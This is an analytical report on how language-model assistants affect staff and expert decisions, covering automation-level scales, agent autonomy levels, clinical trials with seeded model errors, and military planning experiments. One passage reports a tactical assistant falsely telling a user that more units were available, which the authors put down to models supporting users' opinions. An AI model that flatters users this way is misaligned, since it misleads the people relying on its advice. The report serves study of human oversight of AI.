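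Recalibration would change the "highly confident" of the worked example to 10%. This is much less alarming but not much more useful, since the officer already knew that 5% of contacts were hostile. The 10% also depends on the base rate. If hostile contacts rose to 20% of the total, 33% of the contacts labeled "highly confident" would be hostile. A staff should therefore record the hit and false-alarm rates and recalculate when the situation changes. If the enemy changes how it moves or hides, those rates may change too, and the old cases will no longer be a safe guide.

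## Where does a staff assistant sit on the scales of automation?

A staff assistant has no fixed place on the scales of automation because the share of the work the model does varies with each request. The scales are still useful because they distinguish the parts of a task that a machine can take over, and because researchers have tested how people are affected as machines take over more of those parts.

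### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface could work underwater machines with a computer's help. A research arm of that period could unscrew a nut at the press of a button by following steps that the operator had stored earlier, and the operator could stop it at any moment. Sheridan and Verplank ranked such arrangements on a ten-level scale, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

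| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
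| 10 | Decides and acts without the person |

These levels mostly describe who makes the decision and who carries it out. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so a system is described by four levels instead of one.

The Patriot mode in which the system fires unless the operator objects is at level 6. In the four-stage scheme, it is highly automated at every stage, from finding objects to launching the missile. If the crew switches to the mode that waits for consent, the system drops to level 5. Unlike the single number, the four-stage profile shows that only the decision stage has changed. The software still produces the tracks and labels that the operator relies on when giving consent.

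### What more automation does to people

The best summary of the evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage or also automated a later stage. The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the systems within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

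τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three systems make three pairs. If performance rises with automation in two of the pairs and falls in the third, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
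| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it stopped working. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, tended to fall as automation rose, but of the 11 experiments that measured it, four found no effect and two found the opposite. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action, with τ at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This has become a popular argument for letting machines inform people but not advise them. The −0.90 figure is fragile, though, because the individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

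A breakdown in these experiments also meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, much as when a headquarters loses its connection. A staff assistant more often fails by giving a wrong answer that looks normal. The meta-analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice under situation awareness, where the evidence is weaker. The 1994 flight-planning study, though small, is closer to the staff's problem because its computer suggested a poor route.

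### Three requests to the same assistant

An intelligence officer might make three requests in one morning. The table gives one reasonable classification of them.

| Request | Acquiring | Analyzing | Selecting | Acting | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate these intercepts" | None | Low | None | None | 1 |
| "Summarize them" | Medium, since the model leaves some material out | High | None | None | 1 |
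| "Recommend a course of action and draft the order" | High, if software searches for the reports | High | High | Low, since an officer sends the order | 4 |

The ten-level scale puts translation and summary together at the bottom because neither offers the commander an option. The four-stage scheme separates them, but both scales measure how much the machine does, not how much of its work a person can check. An officer who doesn't read the language can't check even a plain translation, so he may depend on the model more for that than for a plan he could have written himself.

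The third request is even harder to place on the scales because one reply covers all four stages. A Patriot operator can object to a label before any missile launches, but the officer receives the facts, the assessment, the plan and the order in one document. Unless he splits the request, he cannot correct the assessment before the model builds a plan on it.

The wording of a request sets the assistant's level of automation. An officer who asks "What could we do?" is using it at level 2, "Give me the three best options" puts it at level 3, and "Which one should we choose?" puts it at level 4. In older systems, an engineer fixed the level or the crew selected it with a switch, and the setting was visible. With a staff assistant, two officers can work at different levels without either knowing. The model can also go beyond the request, such as by ending a summary with a recommendation. CSET,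 a research center at Georgetown University, warns that flexible decision aids without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

The most serious problem is that a summary can settle the decision. At the invented brigade, the summary omits the trucks with bridging equipment. The commander who reads it keeps all his authority. He considers every option he can think of and reinforces the northern road, because nothing he has read gives him a reason to guard the river. On the ten-level scale, this counts as no help with the decision. An assistant that recommended the same road but showed him the patrol log would rate level 4, yet it would leave him better placed to choose well.

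The meta-analysis doesn't show which of those two assistants is safer. Its method cannot rank a high level of automation at an early stage against a low level at a later one, and none of the 18 experiments made that comparison. A rule that restricts recommendations but not summaries therefore goes beyond the evidence.

### Are levels worth keeping?

The best-known official criticism comes from *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In a briefing, the board recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. It also described autonomy as a capability, or a set of them, and warned that designers often overlook how the person and the machine will work together. According to Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), the framework was to have three facets, including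 the scope of control. With that facet, a designer would at least have to consider whether a machine serves a single vehicle's operator or a commander, which a level from 1 to 10 leaves out.

Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail in real settings. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of artificial tasks. Their criticism applies to the meta-analysis, since most of its participants were students. It applies even more when the models are used to describe a headquarters, where a dozen people may edit a plan before the commander sees it.

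Another objection is that a single scale treats more automation as less human control. Software that translates every intercept and links each sentence to the recording automates more than a dictionary does, but it gives an officer who reads the language more control because he can check many more intercepts.

Defenders can reply that much of this criticism concerns a misuse of the scales, which describe functions, not products, so nobody has to give "the assistant" a single level. A staff can rate translation low on analysis and order drafting high on decision selection, even when the same software does both. This is close to the view of the board, whose report used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits, according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends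 the four-stage scheme he helped write and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions can answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

The reply is convincing for a Patriot, because an engineer can list its functions, but less so for a language model, because its users keep inventing new ones. A staff could classify its 20 most common requests, but it would need to revise the list regularly.

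### Grading agents by the user's role

Newer scales grade AI agents instead of automation in general. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They name five levels after the role that remains for the user:

1. An **operator** makes the plan and calls on the agent for help.
2. A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
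3. A **consultant** gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An **approver** responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent.
5. An **observer** can read the logs and switch the agent off.

This scale suits a staff better than the older ones in one respect, because a commander can turn a role into an order, such as "On this task you are a collaborator, so edit the plan before the agent starts." It also treats autonomy as the developer's choice, so a very capable model can still have a low level of autonomy.

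But Feng and colleagues put summaries on request at the lowest level, where the user is in charge. They say agents at this level leave subjective judgments, such as which sources are more reliable, to the user unless explicitly asked to make them. A summary of conflicting reports can hardly avoid such judgments. Like the ten levels, the role scale therefore misses the judgment that goes into a summary, which matters when rules depend on the level. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on a scale, which is a fair argument for having one. But if a headquarters set its checks by role alone, summaries would get the lightest ones.

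Even the names of the levels are confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. On one, the "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person invokes it, while on another the consultant is the user and the agent takes the initiative. Two units that both report "consultant level" could therefore be using AI in nearly opposite ways.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test in which an evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds approvals, advice and closer collaboration until its accuracy passes a set threshold. The amount of help the agent needed determines its autonomy level. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because a more capable agent will pass with less help, whatever role its designer intended for the user. A staff could still use the result to estimate how much supervision a task requires, provided someone can score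 the answers.

### When the assistant can use tools

An assistant without tools can only produce text. Tools, which are software that lets it search a database, change a file or send a message, extend it into the fourth stage. Suppose the model writes the same order for the northern road in three headquarters. In the first, an officer copies the order into the messaging system, so the assistant stays at level 4. In the second, the assistant sends the order when an officer clicks "approve", which is level 5. In the third, it sends the order after ten minutes unless an officer objects. That is level 6, the same level as the Patriot mode that fires unless the operator stops it.

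Feng and colleagues treat access to tools and autonomy as separate properties. A program that does sums without supervision has high autonomy but can do little else, while an agent with many tools has little autonomy if it asks its user before every step. A staff needs to know both which tools its assistant can use and how much it does without asking. It should also distinguish tools that read from tools that write. A bad search can spoil one briefing, but a false entry in a shared database can become a source for every other section's assistant, and it stays there after somebody corrects the briefing.

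Approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If an agent requests consent 120 times in a shift and each request takes two minutes to review properly, the officer needs four hours. An officer who spends ten seconds on each needs only 20 minutes, but is probably no longer reading them. Feng and colleagues warn of such rubber-stamping, and add that an agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential. For example, moving a symbol on a shared map may look like routine editing even when an artillery unit will use the map.

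One proposal is for an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a new tool could invalidate it. The idea is sensible, but few of the agents that Pentagon personnel have built on GenAI.mil are likely to stay unchanged for long.

### What to record instead

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a decision aid, and that units document both the system's flaws and their users' mistakes. A single level would help with neither. For any reply that feeds into a decision, a unit could record:

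- the exact request, the date and the model version
- which of the four stages the reply covered, including any that nobody asked for
- which reports the model received and which ones the search left out
- what the officer had read for himself before he saw the reply
- what the assistant could change or send, and until when a person could stop it
- whether the officer accepted, edited or rejected the reply, how long he took, and any error that came to light later

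For the brigade's northern road, the record would show that the reply covered the first three stages, that 60 reports were received and 340 left out, that the officer had read none of the 340, and that the assistant had no power to send anything. The commander would learn far more about the risk from this record than from "level 4". The format works equally well for the summaries that the scales put at the bottom, and it would suit the courses of action that software generated in the Air Force's trials.

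Software can fill in most of these entries, but the officer has to supply what he read beforehand. The time he took is especially useful. If a section accepted all 300 drafts it received in a month, the assistant may be excellent or nobody may be checking its work. A median of eight seconds per draft would suggest that nobody is checking.

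## Do experts judge better with a language model?

In most controlled studies, professionals did better on written test cases with a language model than without one. But a large trial with real patients found no clear benefit, and wrong advice from a model misled some experts badly. All of these studies randomly assigned people to different kinds of help, and several also scored the model working alone, so the results can show what the person and the model each contribute.

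### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The patients saw clinical officers, health workers with a three-year diploma. Of the 103 clinicians, 52 had the assistant in their electronic patient records. It worked as a critic, checking their notes and raising a red alert when it rated an entry as wrong or harmful.

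Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the assistant may have made no difference.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the assistant, compared with 90 of 675 at another. If some clinics had sicker patients, the raw rates would partly reflect that. The adjustment is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment should be treated with some caution.

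Experts also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant (interval 1.28 to 2.36). The notes improved more clearly than the patients' health, perhaps because treatment seldom failed in either group. If a headquarters judged its assistant by the quality of briefings, it could likewise see an improvement without making better decisions.

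The clinicians erred mainly by neglecting good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as at least mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, and at least 634 of those were responses to sound alerts. This is close to the opposite of automation bias. The totals don't show how clinicians handled the 42 unsafe alerts, but independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's deaths or hospital admissions to the assistant.

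### The person, the model and the pair

Most other medical trials use vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

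The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two percentage points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little from it because they asked it poor questions or dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial tested neither explanation. *Augmentation or erosion* points this out and notes that the result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

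*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reported a better trial result. Ninety-two American doctors decided how to treat the patients in five vignettes, receiving new information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

Treatment decisions resemble a staff's work more than diagnosis does, because there may be no single right answer. But the graders gave points for good ideas and did not deduct any for bad ones, which favors long answers. After adjustment for length, the gain was 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Reviewers rated 7.7% of the responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it as potentially causing severe harm, so the model seems to have added good ideas without removing the dangerous ones.

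*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, found the largest gain. All 58 doctors who completed the trial had been trained to use language models. Those with access to one scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had access to it (5.5 to 17.5). LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, identifies the model as GPT-4o.

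In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the model each analyzed each case, and the model then compared the two analyses and criticized both. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they went first (a gain of 6.8 percentage points, 4.0 to 9.6) and 85% when the model went first (a gain of 9.9 points, 4.7 to 15).

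A simple way to compare these trials is to ask how much of the model's lead over the doctors disappeared once they could use it:

share of the gap closed = (pair − person) / (model − person)

A result of 0% means the doctors gained nothing, and 100% means they matched the model. A result above 100% would mean the doctors and the model together did better than either alone.

| Trial | Doctors | Doctors with model | Model alone | Gap closed |
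|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 12% |
| *GPT-4 assistance* | 36% | 43% | 44% | 89% |
| *LLM-trained physicians* | 43% | 71% | about 83% | 71% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 66–83% |

The last column uses adjusted differences where the trials report them. Everett and colleagues give more than one figure for the model's own score. In all four trials the pair scored lower than the model alone, though in two the difference was not significant. The shares are rough. For the first trial, the interval would run from −25% to 50% even if the model's lead were known exactly.

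The trials also differ too much to rank the ways of working with a model. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the first two results may differ because of the task, the available information, the scoring or how the doctors used the model. The Pakistani doctors started from a much lower score, so they had more room to improve.

### When the advice was wrong

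Average scores don't show how people respond to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested this with seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers place in an aid's output to see whether users catch them. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six vignettes, but for half of the doctors, three of the six contained errors.

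Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The drop must have been larger among doctors who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

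The paper attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but the trial had no group without ChatGPT. A doctor who would score 75% alone and 85% with correct advice would score ten points lower with wrong advice, even if he recognized and ignored it. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the lack of correct advice rather than from doctors being misled.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that compared management consultants working with and without GPT-4. The participants were 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group, and about half of them planned the launch of a new shoe. Of these, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the 18 subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

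The other 373 consultants advised a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would struggle. Of the consultants working without GPT-4, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those working with it. The loss was about 14 points, and the standard errors in the paper imply an interval of roughly 3 to 24 points.

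The wrong recommendations also read better when GPT-4 had helped. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated each recommendation from 1 to 10 for how coherent and persuasive it was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without GPT-4 averaged 5.3, and those with it scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher after adjustment. A commander who judges a plan by how well his staff argues for it would have been more likely to accept these mistakes.

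In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors worked with whatever errors the model made on its own. Among doctors who assessed a case before seeing the model's opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. One doctor in the other group noticed that the model's output included a fever for a patient whose temperature in the vignette was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold. He could catch the error because the vignette was short and in front of him.

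Poor advice doesn't always lower performance. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people made forecasts on six questions. One group could consult a model instructed to give high-quality advice, and another could consult a model that the researchers had made overconfident and prone to ignore base rates. Both groups forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than a third group, which had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Without one unusual question, the gain was 41% with the good advice and 29% with the poor advice.

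Forecasting is closer than diagnosis to judging what an enemy will do. But the participants were not necessarily experts, and the comparison group used a weaker model rather than working alone. The poor adviser was also consistently overconfident, whereas the doctors received specific wrong answers. People may be able to discount consistent overconfidence more easily than they can spot one wrong diagnosis among several good ones.

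Skill seems an unreliable guide to who will benefit. Among the consultants given the shoe task, both the weaker and the stronger half gained from GPT-4, though the weaker half gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of law school exams in which the weakest students improved greatly with AI and the strongest did worse, and a study of small businesses in Kenya in which the weaker owners did worse. A headquarters therefore can't assume that an assistant is safest with its most experienced officers, or with its most junior.

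### Training, order and warnings

The trial in Pakistan can't show that training caused the large gain among trained doctors, because both groups were trained and only access to the model differed. Even so, people often cite that gain as a reason to recommend training. The trial with seeded errors can't isolate the effect of training either. It shows that 20 hours of training didn't make doctors immune to errors, but they might have done even worse without it.

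Dell'Acqua and colleagues did vary training, but only slightly. Some of the consultants with GPT-4 also received videos and documents on how to write good prompts. This training improved their work on the shoe, but only 60% of them got the brand question right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 without the training. The difference is just short of significant (p = 0.08), but it suggests that teaching people to prompt a model better can also make them rely on it where they shouldn't. A course for staff officers should probably spend as much time on tasks the assistant gets wrong as on prompting.

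Workflow seems to matter too. Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes as Goh and colleagues, found a larger gain, and credit it to their design. However, they had no group with ordinary GPT-4, and 39% of their doctors already used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The baseline of 75% also came from the first answers of the doctors who later received the model's opinion, so some of their improvement may reflect a second look at the case.

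Overall scores didn't differ significantly by whether the doctor or the model went first, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors did 8.9 points better when the model went first (1.1 to 16). This seems to contradict the older advice to let the person go first. The likely explanation is that the model was usually right, so doctors who anchored on its answer tended to anchor on a good one. The same habit would have hurt them on the consultants' brand question.

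The model also anchored on the doctors' answers, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% of the time when the model had. An officer who makes his own assessment first should therefore leave it out of the request.

In a newer trial of warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4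 to 13.9).

This is encouraging because the warning takes the user almost no time. But the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and it tested errors that the researchers planted in one model's answer. Other models have a good chance of spotting such errors if they have the full case, but not if they all lack the same report.

### Why the model's score doesn't settle who should decide

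In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the model scored higher alone than with a doctor, but they warn against removing the doctor on that basis, because people had already found the relevant facts and put them in order for the model. Four physicians chose the six cases from a collection of 105 and left out extremely rare conditions. Clinicians had examined the patients, ordered tests and summarized the findings. The researchers then refined a prompt and entered each case into GPT-4.

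The cases were also known to be answerable, since each came from a real patient and included enough information for graders to recognize a good answer. In ordinary work, the best response may be to go back and examine the patient, or to send another patrol, but people working from a fixed vignette get little credit for noticing that an important fact is missing.

Suppose a model beats a person by g points on complete cases, while the person beats the model by h points on cases where the file is wrong or incomplete, because he can phone someone or go and look. The person does better overall if the share of incomplete cases is above

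g / (g + h)

None of the vignette trials measured h, but if h were 40 points and g were 16, the figure from the trial by Goh and colleagues, the threshold would be about 29%. A hospital with good records may be below that, but a brigade in contact with the enemy could easily be above it.

The person usually reviews the model's advice, so staffs rarely have to choose between the two. For example, a model might make 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. An officer might correct six of the ten wrong ones but overrule nine of the right ones. Together they would be right 87 times, so the model would look better alone. The officer's review would still be worthwhile if the six errors would have killed people and the nine changes only slowed the advance.

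These arguments don't prove that a person should review everything. The Kenyan clinicians rejected much sound advice, and an officer who overrules his assistant out of habit also does harm. To decide which tasks need his review, a staff would have to count the errors he corrects and those he introduces, and weigh their consequences.

### From the clinic to the headquarters

An enemy who learns how an assistant ranks reports can feed it decoys and false radio traffic, whereas a disease doesn't change its symptoms when a hospital buys new software. Such deception would concentrate the assistant's mistakes in the cases that matter most to the enemy, and an average error rate measured on test cases without deception would be far too low.

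Rank could make wrong advice harder to resist. The participants in these trials answered cases individually, and nobody senior to them had already endorsed the model's view. A captain who doubts the assistant's recommendation may also have to contradict a colonel who has accepted it. But a headquarters has several people who can check a plan, so others may catch an error that one officer misses.

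Time pressure could also make an assistant either more or less helpful. In the treatment trial, doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra time may explain a little of their gain. On the brand question, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and were wrong more often. A headquarters that adopts an assistant mainly to save time is more likely to get the consultants' result than the doctors'.

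The lack of ground truth is harder to overcome. Researchers in the Kenyan trial could count treatment failures, but even with thousands of patients they couldn't establish whether the assistant helped. No brigade will fight thousands of comparable battles, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected. A staff can score its assistant on exercises and factual questions, but those scores won't directly measure whether the staff makes better decisions with it in war.

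Most of these results come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the consultants' version dates from April 2023. A current model might solve the brand question easily, so the size of the losses in these trials is weak evidence about a present-day assistant. Better models don't remove the problem of wrong advice, however, because an officer who sees fewer errors may stop looking for them. The trial with ChatGPT-5.1 doesn't show whether this happens, since half of its recommendations were wrong by design.

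## What have military and intelligence trials found?

Military trials have found that software can draft plans far faster than people can, and that it can help analysts find facts, but none has shown that a staff makes better decisions with a language-model assistant. The most impressive figures come from the US Air Force's own announcements. The two controlled experiments that tested a language model on a military task had only 10 and 29 participants, and one found a gain and the other a loss.

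### How good are the Air Force's fast plans?

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week Air Force events in Las Vegas. Programmers from private companies and the Air Force write planning tools, and military crews try them in simulated combat. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans, not a commander that orders attacks. The published accounts don't make clear which tools used language models.

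In the first experiment, in April 2025, American and Canadian crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports the service's claims that decisions took one-seventh of the time and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said machine errors were "on par with human error". Because the unaided run always came first, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

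The second experiment, in July, was about choosing a weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude said the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times as fast. But Claude said its plans weren't necessarily viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

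The official account was more favorable. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was as accurate as people, and one change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The higher figure is therefore a forecast. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of those would be invalid, and no crew could read all 300. Checking even ten plans at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew needed to write three of its own.

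The third experiment, in September, produced the most quoted figures. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to write plans, and 48% of the plans were viable. The best software tool took under a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force judged the plans itself. The article doesn't give the number of plans, the scoring rules or the other tools' results.

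Comparing the best tool with the average crew flatters the software. Suppose six tools each wrote 30 plans and every tool had a true success rate of 90%. The best of the six would still score about 96% on average, through luck. Luck of this kind can't account for a gap as wide as 97% against 48%, but the conditions may account for much of it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

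- The organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
- Crews and software received about 20 pages of new material, which people partly forgot.
- The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use.

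Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 67% of plans would have no errors.

His team observed no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but the experiment was a poor test of the error Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so human operators announced effects such as a closed airfield. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of whether the software now accounts for clouds when it chooses a sensor.

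The 97% figure also measures only the software's own plans, not what a crew does with them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using a draft as a starting point is sensible, but the airline pilots who started from a computer's route tended to stay close to it. An experiment would have to score the crews' finished plans to show whether they corrected the remaining 20%.

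The Air Force has since held another DASH experiment, with a Space Force officer or enlisted member leading the crew. After each run, with or without the companies' tools, software displayed measurements so that crews and programmers could immediately see what had helped. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures. Ohlund says the scenarios are moving toward problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to a staff's work, but they will make "viable" harder to define.

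### Does the person using the assistant do better?

A British experiment found that people did slightly worse with a language-model assistant when they were busy. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested software made by the simulation company CAE. A scientist from Dstl, the British defense ministry's research laboratory, co-wrote the paper. Ten CAE employees without military experience guarded a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

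The assistant used three OpenAI models. One wrote an overall plan at the start, a faster one suggested the next step whenever the situation changed, and GPT-4o answered questions. Each participant did four ten-minute runs, with and without the assistant, against either five or 14 threats. The researchers varied the order of the runs, so practice can't explain the results, though it might explain those of the first DASH experiment.

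| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five threats: investigated | 100% | 96% |
| Five threats: resolved | 80% | 76% |
| Fourteen threats: investigated | 84% | 67% |
| Fourteen threats: resolved | 42% | 41% |

Only the drop from 84% to 67% was statistically significant. It means participants left about two more of the 14 threats uninvestigated with help than without it. Price and colleagues call performance "comparable" in their conclusion, which understates this loss.

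Eye tracking may explain this result, since participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and looked at the map less. They asked it just one real question or so per run. The task was simple enough that they may not have needed advice, and a better screen layout might have distracted them less. But the result comes from the company that built the assistant, even though it had good reason to want a better one.

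The assistant also made mistakes. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where the map showed water. When a participant asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although its instructions listed only one. Price and colleagues attribute the second mistake to models' tendency to support the user's opinion. They judged most of the advice credible but didn't measure its accuracy.

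In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested deepCOM, a program that uses a language model to search and summarize documents, and found a clear benefit for intelligence work. Three of the four researchers were from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, and the fourth was from Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 soldiers, mostly students of intelligence, to work with or without the AI functions, and analyzed results for 29. All had the same 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, of which only about a third were directly useful. The control group had an ordinary keyword search. Participants had 25 minutes to answer questions and cite sources, then five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Seven experienced analysts, who worked without AI and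 took nearly four hours on average, supplied the standard for scoring.

Soldiers with the AI functions scored 18.2 points and the control group 11.5, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.007). Their probability estimates were somewhat closer to the experts', though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Despite their higher scores, they were no more confident than the control group.

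DeepCOM users' gain over keyword searchers came mostly from questions that called for a short factual answer. The two groups didn't differ significantly on questions that required an argument. DeepCOM helped people find facts, but there is little sign that it helped them weigh those facts. Keyword searchers also had less time left for the later questions, so part of the gain came from speed.

Two questions were traps, and the AI search answered both wrongly. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the right answer was "none". Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers copied the wrong answers, but the AI group did better on every question but one, so it apparently did better on at least one of the traps despite the search's wrong answer. A soldier who opened the cited article could see that it didn't name another country.

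The two experiments are too small and too different for their contrasting results to offset each other. The results probably differed because deepCOM reduced the amount its users had to read, while CAE's assistant gave its users more to read when they needed to watch a map.

### Do military users follow wrong advice?

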